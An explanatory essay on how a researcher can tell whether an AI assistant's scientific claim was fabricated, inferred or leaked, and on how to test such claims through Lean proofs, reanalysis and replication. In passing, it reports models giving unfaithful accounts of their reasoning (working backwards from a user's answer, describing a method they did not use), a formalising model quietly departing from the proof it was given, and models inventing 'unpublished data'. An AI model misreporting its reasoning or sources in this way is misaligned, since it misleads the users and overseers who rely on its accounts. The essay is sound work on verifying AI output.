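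The number can also persist because the model is still inferring it. If other papers have widely reported the 400 nanomolar value, the model may have learned it in training and can make the same inference without the document. The biochemist can test this by asking for the two premises separately, in a session that contains neither paper.

A fabricated number may disappear too when she removes the two papers. With relevant papers in front of it, the model may make up a number similar to theirs, while without them it may become more cautious and respond that it has no data. To check for this, she could replace the two papers with others of similar length on the same protein that contain no useful premise. If 40 survives this replacement but disappears when she removes papers without replacing them, the disappearance is evidence of the model's caution, not of inference.

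### Altering the premises

Changing a premise gives a more specific prediction than removing it. If the biochemist changes 400 nanomolar to 4,000 in the first paper, the same reasoning should give about 400 for Y. If she restores that paper and changes the tenfold gain in the second paper to twofold, it should give about 200. A leaked value would stay at 40 in both cases. A fabricated value could be any number, but would be unlikely to match both calculations.

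Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues used a simpler form of this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took passages that answered a question, replaced the answer with another name of the same kind, and checked which name a model gave. Models of that time often gave the original answer, which they had learned in training, even though the passage contradicted it.

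This tendency can make an inference look like a leak. If the relative's affinity is well known, the model may treat 4,000 as a misprint and calculate with 400. The answer would stay at 40, and the biochemist would suspect that it came from the folder. She can reduce this risk by making smaller changes, such as 400 to 900, or by giving the relative an unfamiliar code name. A leak can also look like an inference, because a model may move its answer towards whatever number it has just read. If she types 4,000, a rise to 400 is good evidence that the model did the calculation, but a rise to 3,000 may only be a shift towards the number she typed.

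A model that fails the altered version may still have reasoned its way to the original answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave models 11 familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10. The models usually did better than chance under the new rules, but noticeably worse than under the familiar ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the models partly relied on procedures specific to the usual conditions. People who understand addition also find base 9 harder, so some drop in accuracy is compatible with real reasoning. The researchers therefore checked separately whether each model had understood the changed rules.

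Success on an altered question is the more useful result. If the model gives about 400 when the relative binds at 4,000, and about 200 when the gain is twofold, it can do the calculation, since no file in the folder contains those values. But it could still have copied the 40 in the original run.

### Asking for a derivation

The biochemist can also ask the assistant for a derivation of the number that another expert could check without the model. Each premise must come from a source the expert can open, and each step must be one that specialists would accept or could test. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis meets this standard, because a reader can look up what the two literatures reported about blood and judge the connection.

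A model that inferred a number should be able to show the derivation when asked, while a remembered or leaked number often has none. But a model can also construct a derivation afterwards. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to solve a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number, and mentioned the answer a user had supposedly worked out by hand. The model couldn't compute the cosine. They traced its internal components and found that it worked backwards from the user's answer to choose an intermediate value that would produce it, although the written steps looked like an ordinary forward calculation.

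If the value 40 leaked, the model could construct a derivation to fit it in the same way. Suppose the literature contains ten relatives of Y and ten plausible adjustments for changes in structure. That makes 100 combinations, and if each has a 15% chance of giving a value within a factor of two of 40, about 15 of them will appear to derive the number.

The biochemist can test the derivation by asking the model to justify wrong values too. In separate sessions, she tells it that Y binds X at 2, 40 or 900 nanomolar and asks why. If the three arguments are equally convincing, the one for 40 is poor evidence of how the model originally produced that number. She should also ask for a derivation without giving a value and check whether the model arrives at 40.

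A model can also give a correct answer but be wrong about how it got there. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

For many purposes the false account wouldn't matter. A derivation that an expert can follow gives the claim premises with sources, so other scientists can check it regardless of how the model arrived at it. The claim's origin still matters to the colleague if her measurement led the model to it.

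### Questions whose answers cannot have leaked

All these experiments start from a claim that has already appeared. A tester can also ask new questions whose answers only a small group knows. If the group has kept the answers secret, the model's correct answers can't come from memory or leakage.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics. Eleven mathematicians shared ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published. They released the answers encrypted, so that nobody could read them at first but anyone could later confirm what they contained, and posted their solutions on 13 February 2026. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agent solved six of the ten problems in time, according to most of the experts consulted, though they disagreed about one of the six.

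The organisers did not grade the answers, so that count comes from the developer. They also set no rules for how people should engage with the problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026), so a correct answer to one of the original ten could have involved substantial human help. The second batch is a formal benchmark, in which the organisers themselves tested and graded four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by academic teams, that call publicly available models.

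A model may already have seen the ideas behind a sealed answer. An author may have given a talk on the main idea, discussed it with a chatbot, or proved something that is already in an old paper under another name, as happened with several Erdős problems. The questions can also be used only once, because the solutions are then published. Those to the first batch were on the internet after 13 February, so any model trained later may have seen them.

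Experimental scientists can use unpublished data in the same way. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the effects found in 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. If the model had relied on memory, it should have done worse on studies unpublished when its training ended. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, which is good evidence that it did not need to remember the results.

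The biochemist could try this with 20 molecules whose binding to X her laboratory has measured but never entered into an AI system. If each guess has a 15% chance of falling within a factor of two of the measured value, she would expect about 3 to do so by luck. If the assistant gets 12 right, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because the probability of guessing 12 or more correctly is about 5 in a million.

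She also needs a better comparison than random guessing. If most molecules that her group studies bind X at between 30 and 60 nanomolar, a program that always prints "42" might also get 12 right. The assistant has to beat that program before its score counts as evidence that it can reason about individual molecules. Even a high score would measure only the assistant's general ability, so it would make it more plausible that the assistant inferred the 40 but would not show that it did.

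### Models and searches that stop at a date

Another way to exclude leakage is to use a model trained only on text from before a discovery. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues trained a series of models, each only on text available up to a certain date. They used the models to predict stock returns from the news, a task in which an ordinary model's training data might include what the market did next. Trading on these predictions earned risk-adjusted returns similar to those from a much larger ordinary model, so leakage seems to have contributed little in that case.

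Such a model could show whether a scientific result could have been inferred from the earlier literature. Success would be impressive, but failure would mean little, because models trained on limited text are usually small. Document dates can also be wrong, for example when a scanned book from 1905 contains an introduction from 1960. The person writing the question also knows the result and may reveal part of it. Asking a model trained on text from before 1986 whether fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome gives away the part of Swanson's work that took the most insight.

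Most testers use an existing model whose training ended before the discovery, rather than training a new one, and let it search the web with a date filter. Forecasting researchers often do this so they can score forecasts of events that have already happened instead of waiting for new ones.

As with any live search, later updates and links to newer stories can get past the filter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) adds that a search engine may have no record of when a page first appeared, and that the order of the results can also leak information. A search for "jan 6", limited to articles from before 2020, ranked pages on American politics high, although the date had no strong connection with politics until the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A search for enzymes of a certain type could similarly favour a once-obscure paper because a later discovery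 had made it famous.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often this happens. It tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and DuckDuckGo's on 389:

| Share of questions for which at least one page contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the cut-off date | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

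The study also scored the model's forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with documents free of leaks, barely better than that baseline, but 0.10 with documents that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, so a tester who trusted the filter would have overestimated the model's forecasting skill.

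Some leaks don't mention the event. If a page updated last month lists every approved drug of a certain type, a drug's absence suggests that regulators had not approved it by then. A filter that looks for later dates or telltale words would not catch this. Leaks were more common for older cut-off dates. Over 46% of the pages retrieved for cut-offs in 2021 and 2022 contained later information, probably because those pages had had more time to change. The study recommends searching a frozen copy of the web in which every page has a reliable date.

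### Ten repeats of the enzyme search

Anthropic has published an experiment of this kind on a disputed claim. Its agents found an array of repeated DNA beside an unusual family of reverse transcriptases, and Mestre suspects that his unpublished work or human direction may have helped them.

Smartmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, which summarises Anthropic's technical report, describes the search. The instructions were to find new reverse transcriptase systems, and included a suggestion to look for unfamiliar partner genes next to the enzyme. They did not mention repeats. In the original run, a supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just before the genes of one odd group of enzymes. That agent loaded the DNA into its input as a long string of letters. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026),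 the agent called the stretch "spectacular" and wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye".

Anthropic's team then ran the whole search ten more times. The agents found the same group of enzymes in almost every run, but they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes, so they missed the array all ten times. In separate tests, when the team put the sequence directly into the input, the most capable models recognised the array in at least 90% of attempts.

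The first success could still recur despite the ten failures. If each search has a probability p of finding the array, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This stays above 5% as long as p is below about 26%, so the data are compatible with any success rate from almost zero to about one in four. Including the original run to get one success in eleven would be misleading, since Anthropic reported that run because it succeeded.

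The failures separate the possible origins poorly. If the agents had no hint, they would find the array only when one of them happened to read the right stretch of DNA, which might be rare. If the model had learned from Mestre's drafts that these enzymes sit beside an array, its agents would have had a reason to look there, and in ten runs they never did. That is some evidence against a strong memory of his work. But a faint hint might raise the chance of success only slightly:

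| Assumed chance of success per run | Chance of ten failures |
|---|---|
| 5% (no hint) | 60% |
| 8% (weak hint) | 43% |
| 15% (stronger hint) | 20% |

The failures are three times as likely with no hint as with the stronger hint, but only 1.4 times as likely with no hint as with the weak hint. Repeating the search also doesn't change the disputed factors. If all eleven runs used the same model and instructions, whatever the model had learned in training and any steer from the prompt's writers were present in every run.

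The recognition tests are more informative. When shown the DNA, the model spots the array nine times out of ten, so a leaked draft isn't needed to explain why it noticed the repeats. Yoon and colleagues also attribute the recognition to internal signals in the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This fits a general ability to recognize repeats better than a memory of one family of enzymes. Neither result explains why the agent looked at that stretch of DNA, the step that failed in the other ten runs.

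Changing the DNA sequence would test for leakage more directly. Anthropic could shuffle the letters of the array to remove the repeats, and insert an array with similar repeats next to an unrelated gene. A model that relies on the DNA should report repeats only beside the unrelated gene, while one that relies on a memory of Mestre's work might still mention an array beside the original enzyme. The testers should put these sequences directly into the input, because agents can make mistakes when they fetch data. Anthropic warns in a post on agents in biology that retrieving coordinates from the wrong version of a genome can invalidate the interpretation.

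Outsiders would need the exact instructions to repeat the search. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that the scientists did not describe these instructions in the report they released in September. The instructions could also help determine how much people steered the agents.

### Combining the results

No single experiment identifies the origin of a claim, but several together can greatly change how probable each origin is. Suppose the biochemist's searches have made a public source so unlikely that she can ignore that possibility. Based on what she knows about the assistant, she assigns starting probabilities of 0.6 to fabrication, 0.3 to inference and 0.1 to leakage. The numbers in this example are invented.

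She first asks the question 20 times in new sessions, and 40 recurs in most of them. She estimates the probability of this result at 0.1 under fabrication, 0.6 under inference and 0.8 under leakage. Then she removes the two premises, and 40 no longer appears. She estimates the probability of this second result at 0.5 under fabrication, 0.8 under inference and 0.1 under leakage. After each test, she multiplies the current probability of each explanation by the probability of the result under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that they add up to 1.

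| | Fabrication | Inference | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood that 40 recurs | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the first test | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood that 40 disappears without the premises | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the second test | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

The first test's result makes fabrication less likely and leakage more likely. The second test's result nearly rules out leakage and hardly changes the probability of fabrication. The probability of inference ends up at 79% because both results are fairly likely if the model inferred the claim.

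That figure depends heavily on likelihoods she has only estimated. The next table shows the probabilities after both tests when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Changed assumption | Fabrication | Inference | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| The model has favourite numbers, so a fabricated 40 recurs with probability 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| The leak was only a hint about which papers to combine, so a leaked 40 disappears with probability 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
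| Without the papers the model becomes cautious, so a fabricated 40 disappears with probability 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

If the model tends to produce a particular number, that is enough to make fabrication the most likely origin again. At the end, a partial leak is six times as probable as a leak of the number itself, because the model still can't use a partial leak without the premises.

Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the two tests are independent given the origin, which they may not be. If the model produces 40 out of habit, the habit probably doesn't depend on the two papers, so a fabricated 40 that recurs is also less likely to disappear without them. If she lowers the likelihood of a fabricated 40 disappearing from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of fabrication in the original example falls from 16% to about 4%. With a favourite number, it falls from 58% to about 22%,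 and inference becomes the most likely origin again at 74%.

She can measure some of these likelihoods. To learn how often fabricated values recur, she could ask about 50 nonexistent molecules with invented code names and count how many get the same affinity in most of the assistant's attempts. To learn how often inferred values disappear, she could take pairs whose affinity follows from two papers, confirm that the model can't produce the answer without them, and run the same removal test. She should write down her estimates before she tests the 40, because afterwards it would be easy to choose likelihoods that favour the origin she already suspects.

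## Testing whether the claim is true

The experiments on the assistant give the biochemist only probabilities for where the 40 nanomolar figure came from. She doesn't need to know the figure's origin to find out whether X really binds Y that tightly, because she can measure the binding. The right test depends on the type of claim. A mathematician would check a proof, and a statistician would reanalyze the data.

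### What Lean checks

Mathematical claims are the easiest to test, because a complete proof contains all the evidence for them. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already accepted, or from axioms. An author can skip a step by typing "sorry", but Lean reports this. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on fluid equations, makes the usual declaration that its code has no unproven steps and uses only three standard axioms.

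Anyone can download the Lean code and repeat the check, so readers don't have to take a company's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a proof that passes after an AI system has tried thousands of arguments is as trustworthy as one that passes on the first try.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement written in the code, so a person has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Small differences are easy to miss, such as the fact that 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers. A missing condition can matter much more. The prize version of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force on the fluid only if the force is smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis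 Martínez-Zoroa had already produced singularities with forces that were not smooth enough. If a formal statement left out the smoothness condition, Lean could certify a much easier theorem under the same name.

A theorem can also assume the hard part of a claim. The Lean code for *The Positive Defect Problem* proves theorems about sequences of numbers and functions of time. It does not model a fluid, and the Navier–Stokes equations come in only through hypotheses, which Lean does not check. The paper states this, but a headline calling it a "Lean-verified Navier–Stokes result" would mislead readers.

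People who confirm a statement have to read the theorem and every definition it depends on, but they don't have to follow the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first part of another Millennium problem, on whether Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

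Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof a day later. A later article in the newspaper, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, states that nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement. Its writer seems to have missed the certificate, which the earlier article quotes word for word.

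### What Lean established about Navier–Stokes

The theorem that OpenAI formalised shows that the blow-up described in versions C and D of the official problem can occur in a fluid that starts at rest and whose energy stays finite. It does not settle whether blow-up can occur without an outside force.

OpenAI also published a 166-page paper, but Lean's check of the formal proof does not show that the proof in the paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had used for its formalisation, a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x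 − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the new proof even though the written proof it was supposed to formalise was wrong.

They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail:

- One step solves an equation and needs a limit on how rough the solution can be. The paper claims to control the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean code uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker result.
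- Another step limits the effect of pressure in an argument that two solutions must be identical. The paper's limit depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. Lean's limit also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space, and the code reaches it by a different argument.

The weaker results must be enough for the formal proof, because Lean accepted the whole proof. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's m + 4 estimate cannot rely on Lean's check to show that the estimate is correct.

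Bastounis and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the way AI systems formalise proofs. The system uses the paper as a guide and rewrites its code until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't test whether the code still follows the paper's reasoning, and if the paper contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from the paper.

They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but the paper needs the same refereeing as any other, and that will be slow. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult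 to extract any human understanding from the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review. Its rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the result had no official recognition in late November 2026. The dispute over whether OpenAI's system drew on Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts does not affect whether the theorem is true. OpenAI says an internal investigation has ruled out any use of the drafts.

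### The manuscripts without a formal proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Readers have only the written argument for the rest. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that results without a formal proof may contain errors.

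Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Checking the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, would have caught the sign error, but Lean cannot check whether a paper cites the right people.

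The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. How well this figure reflects the overall error rate depends on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit found them, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. A company audit could have covered every manuscript, but outside readers would have had time for only a few, in which case many more errors could remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

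Checking the rest by hand is difficult because experts can't follow some of the texts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". That is weak evidence against the result, since a model can be wrong about whether a proof is correct.

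Mathematicians could estimate the error rate among the unformalised results by having specialists check 40 of them, chosen at random. If all 40 held up, the error rate would probably be below about 7%, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time. The specialists would have to check all 40, including the unreadable ones, since badly written proofs may be wrong more often.

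### Repeating a data analysis

Other sciences have nothing comparable to Lean. If the 40 nanomolar figure came from a data file and a script, the biochemist can start by rerunning the script with the same data and software versions. If she gets 40, the number is the output of that analysis. If she doesn't, either the record is incomplete or the number came from somewhere else.

A re-run also repeats any mistake in the script. Suppose the experiment used X at 60 nanomolar, and the script reports the total concentration of Y at which half of the X molecules have a Y attached. At that point 30 nanomolar of Y is attached to X. The dissociation constant is the concentration of the Y that remains free, so the true value is

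total Y at the halfway point − half of X = 40 − 30 = 10 nanomolar.

The script will give 40 every time.

An independent analysis has a better chance of catching this. A second analyst gets the raw data and the question, but not the script or the answer, and decides for herself which readings to exclude and which equation to fit. If she gets 10, the two analysts have to find out why they differ. If she also gets 40, the number no longer depends on one person's choices. Both analysts could still have made the same textbook assumption, and neither analysis can detect a contaminated sample. A language model could do the second analysis cheaply, but if the same model wrote the first script, it may repeat the mistake.

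Even a correct analysis can lead to a wrong interpretation. In 2025, Edison Scientific reported an evaluation of Kosmos, its AI system that analyses data, searches the literature and writes up its findings. Evaluators reportedly judged more than 80% of the statements based on data analysis or literature to be right, but only about 58% of the synthesis statements, which combine findings into an interpretation.

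A conclusion can combine several statements of both kinds. If it depends on two results from data, one from the literature and one synthesis, and errors occur independently, the chance that all four are right is about 0.8³ × 0.58, or 30%. A user of such a system should therefore check the interpretation separately, even after confirming every number in the report. Edison published these figures about its own product, so a test by outsiders, on reports they chose themselves, would be stronger evidence.

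### Measuring it again

Analyzing old data can't replace a new measurement. Before the biochemist makes one, she should write down her method, the number of repeats, her reasons for excluding a reading, and which results would count for or against the claim. She might decide that the claim passes if the average of five repeats is between 20 and 80 nanomolar, and fails otherwise. She can timestamp the plan to show others that she didn't change it.

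Without the plan, she might measure 110 and call it "the same order of magnitude", or drop the two highest readings to bring the average down to 75. Neither would feel dishonest at the time, especially if she already believed the claim.

She can also test the reasoning behind the number by making a prediction from it in advance. If the assistant inferred 40 from the rule that a certain chemical group tightens binding tenfold, the rule should work for other molecules too. A molecule that binds X at 3,000 nanomolar without the group should bind it at about 300 with the group. Checking several such predictions on molecules nobody has measured would test the rule much better than measuring Y again.

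A separate laboratory should then repeat the work with its own preparation of X, its own sample of Y and, if possible, a different method. The biochemist shouldn't tell that laboratory what value to expect. If each laboratory's result has a standard error of 20%, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 28% (20% × √2). Values of 38 and 50 would then agree well, while 38 and 95 would differ by more than three standard errors.

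### How often a positive result is right

Even a fairly good test can produce more false positives than true ones if few of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true. Their test detects a true effect 80% of the time (its power) and gives a positive result for a false hypothesis 5% of the time (its false-positive rate).

1. Of the 50 true hypotheses, the test detects 40.
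2. Of the 950 false ones, it gives a positive result for 47.5 on average.
3. So 40 of the 87.5 positive results are right, or 46%.
4. A second, independent test of those 87.5 is positive for 32 of the 40 true hypotheses and for about 2.4 of the 47.5 false ones. Of the hypotheses that pass both tests, 93% are true.

A negative second test would lower the probability that the claim is true from 46% to about 15%. It would not refute the claim, because a test with 80% power misses one true effect in five.

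The 93% figure depends on the second test being independent. If both laboratories use the same contaminated batch of Y, a false positive in the first test may well recur in the second. If false positives recurred half the time, two positive results would make the claim only about 57% likely.

### Searching many candidates

AI agents can generate and test thousands of hypotheses cheaply, which usually means that a smaller share of them is true. With the same power and false-positive rate, these are the chances that a positive result is right:

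| Share of candidates that are true | After one positive test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |

In the bottom row, 10,000 candidates would include 10 true ones. The first test would detect 8 of them and also give about 500 false positives. A candidate that tested positive in two independent tests would still be more likely false than true.

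Trying many analyses on one hypothesis has a similar effect. If an agent analyses each hypothesis in 20 independent ways and reports the hypothesis if any analysis is positive, false hypotheses pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 5% of the hypotheses are true, only about 8% of the reported hypotheses are true, even if every true hypothesis passes. In practice, analyses of the same data overlap, so fewer false hypotheses usually pass.

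Researchers can reduce both problems. They can search one half of the data and test the candidates that pass on the other half, which the agent has never seen. They can also require much stronger evidence for each candidate. With 10,000 candidates, a false-positive rate of 5 in a million would produce an average of 0.05 false positives across the search, though the stricter test would also miss more true effects. Either way, readers need to know how many candidates and analyses the agent tried.

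The same arithmetic applies to written proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Suppose, as an illustration, that such a model correctly solves 10% of its problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the rest. It would produce 400 correct proofs and 72 wrong ones, so about 15% of its apparent successes would be false. A Lean check would remove nearly all of the 72. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how selective the release was.

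### What is known about the ART enzymes

Anthropic's ART system also came from a large search. The report that resulted combines an observation anyone can check with proposals that nobody has yet confirmed:

| Claim | Current support | A test that would add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated DNA lies beside the enzyme's gene | Direct observation in public sequences | Sequencing the virus again, since repeats can cause assembly errors |
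| The enzyme, repeats and partner gene work together | An inference from their position in the DNA | Disabling one part and seeing whether the others still work |
| The system does something useful for the virus | Unknown | Comparing viruses with and without it |
| It can edit genes | A suspicion | Showing that it changes a chosen site in a cell's DNA, and that a disabled version does not |

The size of the search matters most for the second row. If an unrelated feature lies beside one gene in a thousand by chance, a search of the 3,500 enzyme genes the agents picked out will find about three or four cases. Finding the same feature beside related enzyme genes in many different viruses would be much harder to explain as coincidence, provided the viruses had not inherited the whole stretch of DNA from a recent common ancestor.

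Anthropic says its scientists analysed and tested the finding, but Scripps News reports that they have not determined what the sequences do. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary, and said they do not demonstrate gene editing or show in detail what is happening. The work had not been peer reviewed when Scripps News reported on it in October 2026.

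Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic suspects the system could be a new gene-editing mechanism. The conjecture was properly hedged, but it was also the part of the announcement with the least evidence and the most commercial interest. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards, although nobody had shown that ART edits anything.

### Claims that no affordable test reaches

Suppose the assistant adds, "Unpublished data show that Y also slows tumour growth in mice." The biochemist has neither the mice nor the money to test this. In a paper, "unpublished data" normally means the authors have data that readers can request. A language model can produce the same phrase when no such data exist.

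She should ask who holds the data. If the assistant names a laboratory, she can write to it and ask for the measurements. If the laboratory sends them, the claim has a source she can assess. If the assistant names nobody, or the laboratory knows nothing about the data, she has only the assistant's suggestion that Y might slow tumours.

Mathematicians met a milder version of this problem in November 2026, when Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times, a key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released. They promise in the paper to release it. Until they do, outsiders can check the rest of the argument but should describe the result as a claim.

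Some claims that are expensive to test directly have consequences that are cheaper to test. If Y slows tumours by binding X, it should reach X inside tumour cells grown in a dish. A clear failure would be strong evidence against the proposed mechanism, but success would be only weak evidence for it, because many molecules that work in a dish do nothing useful in an animal.

There may be no such shortcut for claims about effects that take decades or samples that no longer exist. If the biochemist still wants to mention one of these claims, she should present it as an untested hypothesis and leave out "unpublished data show", which would lend it her authority. For the tumour claim, she could write: "An AI assistant suggested that Y slows tumour growth in mice. We found no data on this as of 1 December 2026 and have not tested it." Her methods section should give the model's version, the prompt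 and the searches she made.

A researcher who uses the claim should begin any conclusion that depends on it with "if". She should keep the qualification close to the claim, ideally in the same sentence, because a person or program summarising her paper may copy only that sentence.
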